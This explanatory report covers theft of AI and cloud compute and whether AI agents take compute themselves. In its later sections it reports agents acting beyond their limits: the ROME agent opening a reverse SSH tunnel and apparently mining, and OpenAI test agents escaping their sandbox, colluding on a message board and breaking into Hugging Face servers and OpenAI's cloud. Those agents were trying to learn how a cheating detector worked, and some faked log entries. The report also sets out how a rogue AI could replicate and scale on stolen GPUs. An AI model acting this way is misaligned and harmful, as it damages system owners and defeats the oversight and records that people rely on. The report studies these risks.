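$8 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

This is a ceiling that assumes the thief uses the whole quota in all four regions every minute of the day, with equal amounts of input and output. With input alone the figure would be $23,040, and with output alone $69,120. Chat tends towards the lower figure because each new message usually includes the earlier conversation as input.

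In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* raised the estimated maximum cost to a victim to more than $100,000 a day, because Claude 3 Opus, a newer model, could cost two to three times as much to use. Neither figure comes from an actual bill.

Some real bills have come close to these figures or passed them. A small development company in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February 2026 somebody used its stolen key to run up $82,314 on Google's Gemini models in roughly two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). Sysdig reported in 2024 that another victim owed $30,000 after three hours. At that rate a full day would have cost $240,000, more than double Sysdig's ceiling. The ceilings apply to one model on an account with modest quotas, and a large customer's quotas may be far higher.

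### Who wants stolen answers?

Permiso, another security company, published one of its own AWS keys on GitHub as bait, with full logging switched on. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that somebody was using it within minutes. Over two days, the key was used for more than 75,000 successful requests to models, which accounted for most of a $3,500 bill.

The requests came from a service selling sexual role-play with AI characters, and some described child sexual abuse. Permiso's Ian Ahl described the business: "Bad guy hosts a chat service, and subscribers pay them money." The operator uses stolen keys to avoid paying for the subscribers' conversations.

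Sysdig's logs were similar. It recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024, and about 95% of the content was role-play. The most common language was English, followed by Korean. One Russian-language request included personal details that let Sysdig place the writer at a university in Russia, working on a student project about a chatbot for timetables and grades. Amazon and Microsoft restrict their services in Russia, and Sysdig thinks the student reached the model through a bot hosted abroad.

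Some buyers therefore want access that no provider will sell them, and a price cut wouldn't change that.

These samples probably overstate role-play. Permiso and Sysdig both found that some thieves check whether accounts record prompts and avoid those that do, so the researchers could read only the requests of thieves who hadn't checked or didn't care. Bedrock doesn't log prompts and answers by default, so most victims would never learn what the thieves had asked.

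Amazon noticed the exposed key, warned Permiso several times and automatically restricted what the key could do. The restrictions blocked actions such as starting new machines but left the models available. Amazon later added Bedrock to the restrictions. It told Krebs on Security that the researchers had ignored basic security practice and declined to act on its warning, and that Amazon had then restricted the account further and stopped the abuse.

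### The resale market

Thieves who sell access to AI models need working keys or unprotected servers, and a place to sell that access. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes an operation that appears to have had both. Pillar Security, where Cohen and Fogel work, set up decoys that looked like companies' poorly protected AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

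The researchers describe an operation with three stages. Automated scanners search the internet for AI servers that accept requests without a password. Other machines test what those servers can do, on average two to eight hours later. A website then sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the usual price. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

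Cohen and Fogel trace the testing and the website to one person, who uses the name "Hecker". Their evidence for the first link is weaker because it rests on timing, and they acknowledge that the operator may be reading other people's scan results.

The 35,000 sessions also do not amount to 35,000 thefts, and a longer version by Cohen and Fogel attributes them to several groups over 40 days. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for AI systems connected to companies' files and databases. The daily average of 972 doesn't quite match the total either, since 35,000 sessions over 40 days is 875 a day.

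The discount gives a rough cost ratio. If a thief resells every stolen token at 40% to 60% below the list price, each dollar on the victim's bill brings in 40 to 60 cents:

cost ratio = $1 ÷ ($0.40 to $0.60) ≈ 1.7 to 2.5

Sysdig estimated that the mining gang TeamTNT cost its victims $53 for every $1 it made. The ratio for models would be higher if some of the stolen use went unsold, or if customers paid a flat subscription and used a lot. The ratio for models also doesn't apply to victims who run an open-weight model on their own servers, as many of Pillar's targets would. Cohen and Fogel write that such victims pay the full retail price, but their losses are electricity, wear and a slower service, unless their server passes requests on to a paid model.

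### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of resellers, ten unidentified people, after discovering in late July that somebody was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The keys had come from public websites. The group's proxy sent requests designed to resemble legitimate ones, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (2025).

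Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* calls the network Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted and sold them, often at several price levels. Many users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. In an amended complaint, Microsoft named four people, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified two more in the United States and was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors.

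According to Microsoft, two of the defendants had their own versions of oai-reverse-proxy, an open-source proxy program. Brucato had found references to the same program in the first case, so gangs with no known connection were building on the same software.

A court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Members then speculated in their chat channels about who the defendants were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One informant claimed by email that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the email without confirming the number, and its statement gives no figure for the losses.

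The sellers were exposed because they were running a business, with a website to seize, customers to keep informed and colleagues who knew their names. Someone who used stolen keys only for their own work would have had none of these, and Microsoft would have had little to follow except the requests themselves.

### 200,000 requests in two minutes

In May 2026 an attacker used a long-lived key to get into a company's cloud account. At first the attacker's model requests failed, partly because the customer had never completed a form that the provider requires. The attacker obtained a session with administrator rights, probably used it to submit the form, and then started sending requests. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) reports nearly 200,000 requests in the first two minutes, or about 1,650 a second. The provider's throttling, which refuses requests above a set rate, then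 reduced them to a very low rate.

Most of the traffic looked like resold access. The requests varied widely in length and went to many models in many regions, as one would expect from many customers. There were also requests of only one or a few tokens, mostly to one large model in one region. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker used these to check that the service was still working.

*Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) notes that CrowdStrike does not report the bill. At Permiso's average of about 4.7 cents per request, 200,000 requests would have cost roughly $9,300. The true figure could be far lower, because many requests returned errors. Throttling limited the damage within minutes, before any person could have reacted, although the attacker still had working access to the account.

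In the same report, CrowdStrike uses ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques kept by the research organisation MITRE, to classify what attackers did with AI, or to AI systems, from July 2025 to June 2026. Ways of getting access to a model made up 16% of the techniques it observed. Techniques for disrupting or damaging AI systems made up 8%, and the most common of those was "cost harvesting", or deliberately running up the victim's AI bill.

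Neither percentage is a share of attacks or of companies. One attack can involve several techniques, and the 16% includes attempts to break into AI server software, at least one of which ended in cryptocurrency mining. The label "cost harvesting" also fits resale poorly, because a reseller gains nothing from a large bill and would rather the owner didn't notice it. CrowdStrike's other figure, a 171% rise in financially motivated activity aimed at cloud accounts, combines the theft of model access with mining and the theft of credentials and digital money.

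### How METR lost $600,000 of credits without noticing

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, has published an unusually detailed account of a theft it suffered. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks on their own, on a personal machine rented from Amazon (METR, 2026). The researcher had deliberately put the control page on the internet, behind a Google login. An AI had largely written the page's code, and a fault in it switched the login off without warning, leaving the system open for several days.

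METR suspects that the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. Having found the page, the attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it, then arranged a way back into the machine. For three weeks the attacker used the key on models that anyone could buy. The credits consumed would have cost about $600,000:

$600,000 ÷ 21 days ≈ $28,600 a day, or about $1,190 an hour

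That is more than 60% of Brucato's worst case for Claude 2, kept up for three weeks.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. First, its ordinary work looks much like abuse. Large evaluations use enormous numbers of tokens, and tests of unreleased models produce so many strange errors and rate-limit errors, the latter often spurious, that the staff had become used to them. Second, METR's internal dashboard didn't show all its users when a key was hitting its limit. Third, the model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no budget to run out, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key at the time.

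The last reason probably mattered most. Even a careless company eventually gets an invoice if it pays for its tokens, and the Mexican developers could hardly have missed theirs. METR could detect the theft only from the pattern of use, and unusual patterns were common there.

METR therefore lost no money on the tokens. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes the $600,000 as the credits' commercial value rather than a direct financial loss. The developer, which METR doesn't name, bore the cost of producing the answers. That was probably less than $600,000, just as a cloud provider loses less than its list price to a miner. The theft took up METR's staff time and disrupted its work. METR cut off all the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine, wiped the researcher's laptop, and had its security consultants check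 whether the attacker had gone further. It found no sign that anyone had reached confidential material, which the researcher couldn't access anyway.

The developer had handled every stolen request, but METR says it discovered the theft itself and told the developer. Heavy and erratic use by a testing organisation may not have looked suspicious.

METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can, and it reviews any application that a researcher wants to put on the internet. In early May it became a target again. It received a tip that hackers were probing its public systems, relying heavily on AI agents to find weak points. They were apparently after money and possibly access to the most advanced models. METR turned off almost everything the public could reach while it investigated, and it believes the hackers got nothing.

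### How model theft compares with mining

The known cases vary enormously in speed:

| Case | Length of use | Cost at list price | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permiso's bait key, 2024 | two days | $3,500 | $1,750 |
| Victim reported by Sysdig, 2024 | three hours | $30,000 | $240,000 at the same rate |
| Mexican developers, February 2026 | about two days | $82,314 | about $41,000 |
| METR, March 2026 | three weeks | about $600,000 | about $28,600 |

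These are cases that somebody chose to publish, so they lean towards large bills, apart from Permiso's experiment. They can't give a typical loss.

Cryptomining can cost a victim as much as stolen model access, but it can earn the thief far less. Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean fraudster, ran up about US$5.2 million at Amazon in no more than three months, or at least $56,000 a day. TeamTNT's known wallets received only $8,100. If the thief in the METR case had resold $600,000 of credits at the discounts Cohen and Fogel report, the thief would have earned $240,000 to $360,000. That is $11,400 to $17,100 a day from one key, more than the $8,500 a day that the Smominru botnet earned in early 2018 from over half a million infected machines.

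METR doesn't say what its thief did with the answers, and a reseller might struggle to find enough buyers. But even at a large discount, the stolen credits could have brought in more than a mining operation that CrowdStrike caught in a company's cloud account in January 2026. The operation's wallet had received 88.89 XMR, about $41,000, probably including coins from other victims. METR's thief would have matched that total by selling less than 7% of the stolen credits at full price.

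Model theft is harder to detect from the victim's side. CrowdStrike notes that each request looks legitimate by itself, and that only the pattern, speed and context reveal the theft. Shivam lists the warning signs as a sudden rise in requests, unfamiliar models or regions, and activity outside working hours. These signs work best for a customer with small, regular needs. They are less useful to a company whose own AI agents run day and night, because it has much less of a normal pattern to compare against.

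The provider is better placed to notice and stop the theft because it handles every request and can cancel the key, which ends the theft almost at once if the thief has no other way into the account. How long the theft lasts therefore depends mostly on how quickly someone notices it. If METR had noticed after one day instead of 21, it would have saved about $571,000 of the credits.

Even a day is too long when the theft is faster. The Mexican company was losing about $1,700 an hour, more than it normally spent on AI in nine months. Amazon offers billing alarms, but an alarm only helps if somebody reads it promptly. A hard spending limit would stop the thief without anyone's attention, but it would also cut off the customer's own service once the limit was reached.

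## Have AI agents taken computing power without permission?

People were behind all the thefts described so far, including the thefts of access to AI models. The best-known claim that an AI agent diverted computing power by itself comes from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The agent reportedly used the power to mine cryptocurrency.

### What the ROME team reported

The claim appears in a few paragraphs of *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on ROME, an agent that writes code and carries out tasks on a computer. The team published the report in December 2025, but few people noticed the passage until the head of another AI company quoted it on X in March 2026, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

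The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts ran in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The servers were trying to reach other machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside hacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times and in several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic consistently occurred while the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent started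 the commands that led to the traffic, although it had not been asked to run them in any of its tasks.

The team describes two actions by the agent. It opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from a machine inside the network that lets a machine outside send commands back in. Firewalls mainly block incoming connections, so a tunnel opened from the inside gets round them. The team also found that GPUs it had set aside for its own work were mining cryptocurrency instead.

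### Did the agent mine any coins?

The team's account is the only evidence that the GPUs were mining, and it gives no coin, wallet, pool, amount or duration. The team doesn't claim that the mining earned anything, and nobody outside the team can tell whether it did. A miner contacts its pool before it has earned anything, and some Monero pools pay out only after a miner has earned 0.25 XMR, so the firewall could have detected mining traffic even if nobody ever received a coin.

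The wallet address would be the most useful missing detail, because researchers could use it to look for payments in pool records and perhaps learn who stood to gain. If it belonged to a known mining gang, the most likely culprit would be a hacker. A new address, or one copied from a tutorial, would fit an agent acting by itself.

Even a successful attempt may have earned very little, because GPUs mine Monero so badly, although other coins suit them better.

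The case also differs from the cloud thefts because the agent used GPUs already assigned to its training rather than a stolen account. The nearest parallel is an employee who mines cryptocurrency on an office computer. The team lost training capacity and paid higher running costs, but gives no figure for either.

### How the story grew

News reports differed on whether the agent mined cryptocurrency or only tried to. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) describes only an attempt. The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* presents the mining as fact, but the article describes the agent as "attempting" to mine. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* also describes the agent as mining.

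The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks, but the team's account contains no such reasoning. The incident database of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, then listed the mining as fact in an entry titled *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*. The entry is labelled as AI-generated, and its explanation of why the case counts as an incident discusses a lawsuit over a chatbot and outages at Amazon, not ROME.

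All these reports identify the agent as ROME, but the team's own passage refers only to "the agent". The passage is in a section on preparing training data. The team had several different models work through tasks to produce examples for ROME to learn from, so the agent may have been one of those models. The passage also mentions reinforcement learning, which points to ROME. The team could clear this up, but neither it nor Alibaba had answered The Block or Axios when they published.

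### Why would a coding agent mine cryptocurrency?

The team calls the tunnel and the mining "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase is ambiguous because an instrumental action is a means to an end, while a side effect isn't aimed at anything.

Reinforcement learning can produce side effects. It strengthens all the steps in a high-scoring attempt, including those that contributed nothing, so a stray command that didn't lower the score could survive. It can also reward agents for breaking out of their limits. OpenAI describes an agent that had to make a social media post show a particular time but had no button for setting it. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, changed the time that way, and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common over one of the training runs OpenAI examined. That agent was doing its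 task, whereas the ROME team says that mining did nothing for the task. Live Science suggests that the idea of mining may have come from ROME's training data.

Semafor links the case to a different idea, "convergent instrumental goals". Safety researchers have long argued that capable AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek money and computing power, because these help with almost any goal. This explanation fits the ROME case poorly. Coins would have been of little use to an agent writing code in a sandbox, and mining took GPUs away from its own training. The agent's written reasoning might show whether it planned to acquire resources for this reason, but the team quotes none of it.

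A third possibility is that the agent was unknowingly running somebody else's attack. It might have read a file with hidden instructions or installed a software package that contained a miner. Either would leave the same record, in which the agent starts a command and a miner that wasn't part of the task contacts a pool. Mining gangs also commonly set up a way back into the machines they infect, which would account for the tunnel. The team later built training examples with malicious files and unsafe packages, so it knew about such attacks, but it doesn't say whether it looked for one here. Until it does, the case is weak evidence that AI agents seek resources.

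### The break-in at Hugging Face

The evidence for what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 is much stronger. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and both companies found the same stolen credentials in separate investigations. OpenAI also gave outside investigators about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular security flaw. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through a shared internal server. They found a way to leave messages for one another on that server, and then to reach the internet through it. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents used the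 message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI safety.

OpenAI and the investigators give somewhat different motives. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find or steal the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the answers without solving the tasks, but expected a program to read their records and disqualify them for cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI wasn't using such a program, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

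On either account the agents wanted to pass a test. They still used a good deal of other people's computing equipment along the way:

- **Hugging Face's servers.** The agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and, with these and some security flaws, ran commands on 41 of the company's servers. They went from controlling one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.
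- **A customer's machine at Modal**, a company that rents out computing. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer, who said the customer had left a page open that let anyone on the internet run code. The agents used the machine to pass on requests and to launch parts of the attack.
- **A small program on Hugging Face.** In May, during unrelated training, an agent used a token that somebody had exposed online to set up a relay for web traffic there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.
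- **OpenAI's own cloud account.** On 19 July, agents got hold of internal credentials and used them to create load balancers, services that direct internet traffic to servers.

The last case most resembles the cloud hijackings, but the agents ordered network services instead of machines, and OpenAI paid for them.

### Did any agent take computing power to run itself?

The published accounts of the Alibaba and OpenAI cases do not describe any agent running its own model on computing power taken without permission. In the Alibaba case, the diverted GPUs were used for cryptocurrency mining. In the OpenAI case, the agents used outside machines to reach the internet, store files and attack other systems, while their models ran on OpenAI's computers.

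The way the attack ended supports this. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control shut them down. Activity then fell sharply, although Hugging Face didn't lock out the remaining agents until the next day. Controlling Hugging Face's servers had not kept the agents that stopped running.

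An agent would have needed a copy of its model's weights to run itself elsewhere, and OpenAI hadn't released the weights of the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI gives sizes for two downloads, 16 and 731 megabytes, both far too small to hold such a model. From 9 to 13 July the agents also stored credentials and attack files in a user's account at another company, but OpenAI doesn't mention any weights among them. An agent could instead have started an open-weight model on a stolen machine, but then a different model would have been continuing its work.

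However, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked some entries in about 7% of the records. The fakes they found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out having missed more convincing ones. Their investigation also stopped at 13 July and left out the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, for which OpenAI's report is the main source. OpenAI has since moved the weights of the internal model, and of others in the same family, into restricted storage.

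The agents had some reason to want more computing power. Each had a limited budget, and agents told one another how much they had left. The agent that started the message board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Others with little budget left agreed to risky experiments that could ruin their attempts but might help the group. In these cases the agents dealt with the shortage by passing on their work, which took nothing from them and required no further break-in.

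OpenAI was also paying for the computers that ran the agents' models. A miner has a reason to steal computing power immediately, but an agent has much less reason to do so while its developer runs it for free. The July attack therefore doesn't show what such agents would do if they expected to be shut down.

### Which steps have agents taken?

An agent that wanted to run itself on stolen machines would have to get in, gain control of suitable hardware, put a model on it and keep it running. The agents in these two cases took the early steps on real systems but not the later ones:

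| Step | What agents have done |
|---|---|
| Find working credentials | Found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| Run programs on other people's machines | Ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and on a Modal customer's machine |
| Start new services with somebody else's access | Started containers in Hugging Face's clusters and load balancers in OpenAI's cloud |
| Use GPUs without permission | Mined on the team's own training GPUs, according to the ROME team |
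| Order GPUs on a stolen account | Not reported in either case |
| Copy a model's weights out of the developer's systems | Not reported in either case |
| Run a copy of a model on stolen machines | Not reported in either case |

OpenAI's agents were taking a test, but the servers and credentials belonged to real companies and people, so those steps count as more than test results. However, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

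OpenAI models have solved 700 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (78%) at least once, which gives a rough measure of their ability at the first stage, getting in. The measure is generous because it counts a task as solved if any of many attempts succeeded, and because the agent starts with a known flaw. Some of the other 198 tasks can't be solved at all. These impossible tasks caused much of the damage, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198.

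In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software it uses in its coding product, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI measured this itself, on the same kind of test, and such instructions would not protect against an agent that someone else ran without them.

The later steps may not be much harder for an agent that has completed the earlier ones, at least on machines like the hijacked Ray clusters, some of which already had GPUs and AI models on them. OpenAI's agents had administrator-level access to clusters at Hugging Face, but they were looking for information about a test.

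## How large could a rogue AI grow on stolen compute?

An AI agent can run only on computers that can hold its model, and most of the machines that cryptomining gangs have hijacked could not do so.

### Why mining runs on anything and a large model doesn't

Monero mining consists of tiny, independent attempts at a puzzle, so a pool can share the work among thousands of scattered machines, and if one disappears the others carry on. Each machine needs a little over 2 gigabytes of memory and exchanges very little data with the pool.

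A large language model needs all its weights in fast memory, close to the processors. To write a single token, the computer reads through billions of weights, and then it does the same for the next token. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral released in the autumn of 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up:

1.05 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 525 GB

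525 GB ÷ 80 GB per GPU ≈ 6.6, so seven GPUs

The official compressed version is larger, at about 610 GB according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), probably because it stores some of the numbers more precisely. It would need eight 80 GB GPUs, leaving only about 30 GB of working memory for the text each agent is processing. Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips, which have more memory each, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*.

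The model uses only about 52 billion of its parameters for any one token. This design, called mixture of experts, reduces calculation but not memory use, because different tokens use different parameters and all of them have to stay in memory. The active parameters alone take up about 26 GB per token. A desktop computer that reads 80 GB a second from memory, a typical speed, would write about three tokens a second if the model fit in its memory. The model doesn't fit, since the usual memory of a gaming computer is 16 to 32 GB, according to Spider's Web.

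Stronger compression helps a little. Lautier lists versions of 233 GB and of 302 to 378 GB, but nobody has published how much quality they lose. Hugging Face's staff ran the model at about 15 tokens a second on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory, which very few people own.

A thief could also try to spread the model across many infected computers. If each had 8 GB to spare, the 525 GB model would need 66 of them. Every token would have to pass through all 66 in turn, which would take about two seconds at 30 milliseconds per hop over the internet. A 1,000-token answer would take 33 minutes and would fail if anyone switched off one of the computers.

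Machines in data centres could share a model more easily. *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies* works through an example with a 10-terabyte model split across 20 servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, and a connection of one gigabyte a second between them. Each token requires sending about 32 kilobytes from one server to the next, so the connection could carry at most 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk halved this to be realistic and found that the GPUs would run at 20% to 25% of capacity. He called the connection borderline but thought it would probably work. So a thief with scattered GPU servers could run a model too big for any one of them, but most of their capacity would go unused.

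### What smaller models change

A capable model can have fewer than a trillion parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compares open-weight models by size and by score on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. The table adds the memory each model would need at half a byte per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | 80 GB GPUs for weights alone | Index score |
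|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | 44 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 7 | 38 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 5 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 276 GB | 4 | 39 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | 2 | 42 |

GLM-5.3-Flash scores higher than Mistral's preview with less than a third of the parameters. It would fit on three GPUs, including one for working memory, and many small companies rent that much hardware.

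Much smaller models can already copy themselves in tests. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of themselves there. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and ran on one A100 GPU, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. An older model with 122 billion parameters needed two H100s and succeeded in 9 of 47. At half a byte per parameter, the smaller model takes up 13.5 GB and would fit on a good gaming card.

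However, a rogue system whose goal was its own survival, rather than some task, might not count switching to a smaller model as survival.

### Three kinds of stolen compute

**Infected ordinary machines** are the easiest to collect in large numbers. The Smominru botnet had more than half a million, but together they could not have run one copy of a large model at a useful speed. They could still be useful to an AI that had GPUs elsewhere. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, built for an isolated test network, that uses a language model to choose its attacks. Copies on machines with a suitable GPU run the model and answer queries from copies on weaker machines. The model on one GPU can therefore direct attacks from many office computers and even household devices.

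**GPU machines** ordered on a hijacked cloud account would give the AI much more. It would control the whole machine, so it could load its own weights or any open-weight model, and no model provider could cut it off. The only limits would be the account's quota and how soon the owner noticed. In the 2025 campaign against AWS customers, the attackers requested GPUs for some of their groups of machines, though they wanted them for mining.

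Hijacking clusters that are already running would yield a similar amount of compute. The largest Ray cluster that attackers are known to have reached would cost more than $3 million a year to rent, roughly as much as 100 A100s.

With **stolen keys to a hosted model**, a rogue AI could run agents without controlling any hardware. An agent that writes 40 tokens a second all day and reads ten tokens for each one it writes would cost about $31 a day at Mistral Large 4's prices, which Lautier gives as $0.70 per million tokens read and $2.10 per million written. It would cost about $360 a day at the prices Anthropic charged for Claude 2 in 2024. The thief who used METR's key spent about $28,600 a day, enough to run about 900 such agents at the Mistral prices or 80 at the Claude 2 prices.

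But the provider keeps the weights and can end all of those agents at once by cancelling the key. If the key gives access to the same model that the rogue agent runs on, the extra agents are real copies of it, but they too stop when the key is cancelled. Anything the agents had already produced, including any stolen passwords, would remain.

### How many GPUs could a thief hold at once?

Owners keep finding and shutting down hijacked accounts, so a thief has to keep taking new ones. At a steady rate, the total settles at:

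GPUs held = accounts taken per day × days until shutdown × GPUs per account

A thief who takes three accounts a day and keeps each for five days will hold 15 from the fifth day on, because each day's three new accounts only replace the three that are lost. This follows from Little's law, which also gives the average number of people in a queue.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts taken per day | 1 | 3 | 10 |
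| Days until shutdown | 1 | 5 | 21 |
| GPUs per account | 8 | 32 | 96 |
| **GPUs held** | **8** | **480** | **20,160** |
| Copies of a trillion-parameter model | 1 | 60 | 2,520 |
| Agents on that model | 10 | 600 | 25,200 |
| Agents on a one-GPU model | 80 | 4,800 | 201,600 |

The figure of one to ten accounts a day is a guess and the weakest input, because nobody publishes a count of hijacked cloud accounts, let alone of those that can order GPUs.

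The number of days a theft lasts has better support. Some thefts of model access ended within hours, while METR took three weeks to notice that its own access had been stolen. Mandiant's median of 14 days for intrusions of all kinds falls within that range. For GPUs per account, eight is the smallest number of 80 GB chips that can hold Mistral's official compressed model file. Renting 96 would cost about as much as renting the big Ray cluster.

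The table also assumes that each copy of the model serves ten agents at once by dividing its time among them, and the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower. NVIDIA claims that its newest systems, running Mistral's previous large model at 40 tokens a second for each user, produce more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt, up to ten times what the older H200 chip does. At a tenth of that rate, eight H200s could serve about 130 agents if each chip and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts. That estimate rests on a manufacturer's best result with tuned software, and stolen machines of mixed ages would do much worse. With only 30 GB of working memory, they would also run out of space before processing speed became the limit.

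The high estimate is about 2,500 times the low one, so the formula can't predict how large a rogue AI would get. Known thefts help to narrow the range. At $3.50 an hour, a GPU costs $84 a day, so the three estimates are worth about $670, $40,000 and $1.7 million a day. Ho Jun Jia, the Singaporean fraudster, used at least $56,000 of Amazon's computing a day, and METR's thief used about half as much in credits. The middle estimate is therefore about as large as the biggest single thefts on record, each the work of one person or a small group.

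The high estimate is hard to believe for an ordinary thief. It amounts to 30 simultaneous thefts the size of Ho's, or about $620 million a year. It also assumes that the thief hijacks ten accounts a day whose owners each take three weeks to notice that they are losing $8,000 a day. METR's three-week theft is the exception, but large thefts usually get noticed sooner than small ones, so the high values for days and GPUs are unlikely to occur together.

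### When the agents do the stealing

For a human gang, the number of accounts taken per day depends on how many hours its members work and how good their tools are. An AI could use its stolen compute to steal more. In the middle estimate, 600 agents take three accounts a day, or one for every 200 days of an agent's work. At a slightly higher rate, the number of agents would grow and they would take still more accounts, while at a slightly lower rate, the number would shrink towards zero. A small change in skill or in the speed of detection could therefore determine whether a rogue AI dies out or grows until something else stops it.

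Copying itself would not slow a rogue AI down much. In the tests by Air and colleagues, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. Starting from one copy, an AI that doubled every hour would reach the high estimate of 2,520 copies in about 12 hours, long before most companies notice an intruder.

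Growth that fast would need a supply of suitable targets, which Air and colleagues think is the real limit. Each target must have enough GPU memory, be reachable over the internet and have a flaw that the model can exploit, and they say that few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. Their experiment did not test this limit. The agent had the name of each target, and each had a single easy flaw, no defences and login details stored where the agent could find them. Real servers are seldom this easy to attack. When the larger Qwen model had to repeat the process against new kinds of flaw, its success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

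The supply is growing, though. Even if only one in a hundred of the 200,000 Ray servers visible in late 2025 had a usable GPU and no password, that would be 2,000 clusters.

According to a reply in the 2026 forum discussion *adaptive agentic worms are here*, a hundred campaigns like the one against Hugging Face, aimed at large companies, would attract attention very quickly, but an AI could instead use its compute to steal much more compute. That would also attract attention, because stealing compute means breaking into systems. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would therefore have to grow more slowly than it otherwise could.

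### METR's argument and the replies

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) argued that no decisive barrier would stop rogue AI agents from multiplying to a large scale, though METR's staff disagreed about this. The argument doesn't depend on stolen compute, because an AI with money can rent or buy machines.

METR's Hjalmar Wijk had made a similar case that year in a debate under the forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, which called for a treaty to stop such systems from spreading. Wijk listed three obstacles for an AI that already had money: getting the GPUs, setting them up, and avoiding the police and anyone else trying to shut it down. He thought an AI about as capable as a person could overcome all three. Many GPUs are in private hands, and no government tracks them. The AI could pay people to buy more in shops or to set up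 fake companies that order them. It could rent space from data centres that ask few questions, and divide itself into hundreds of separate groups so that finding one would not reveal the others.

Another participant wrote that they had rented three machines with eight H100s each the week before without an identity check. The mining cases also support Wijk here, since Parks and Ho both lied about who they were to get their cloud accounts.

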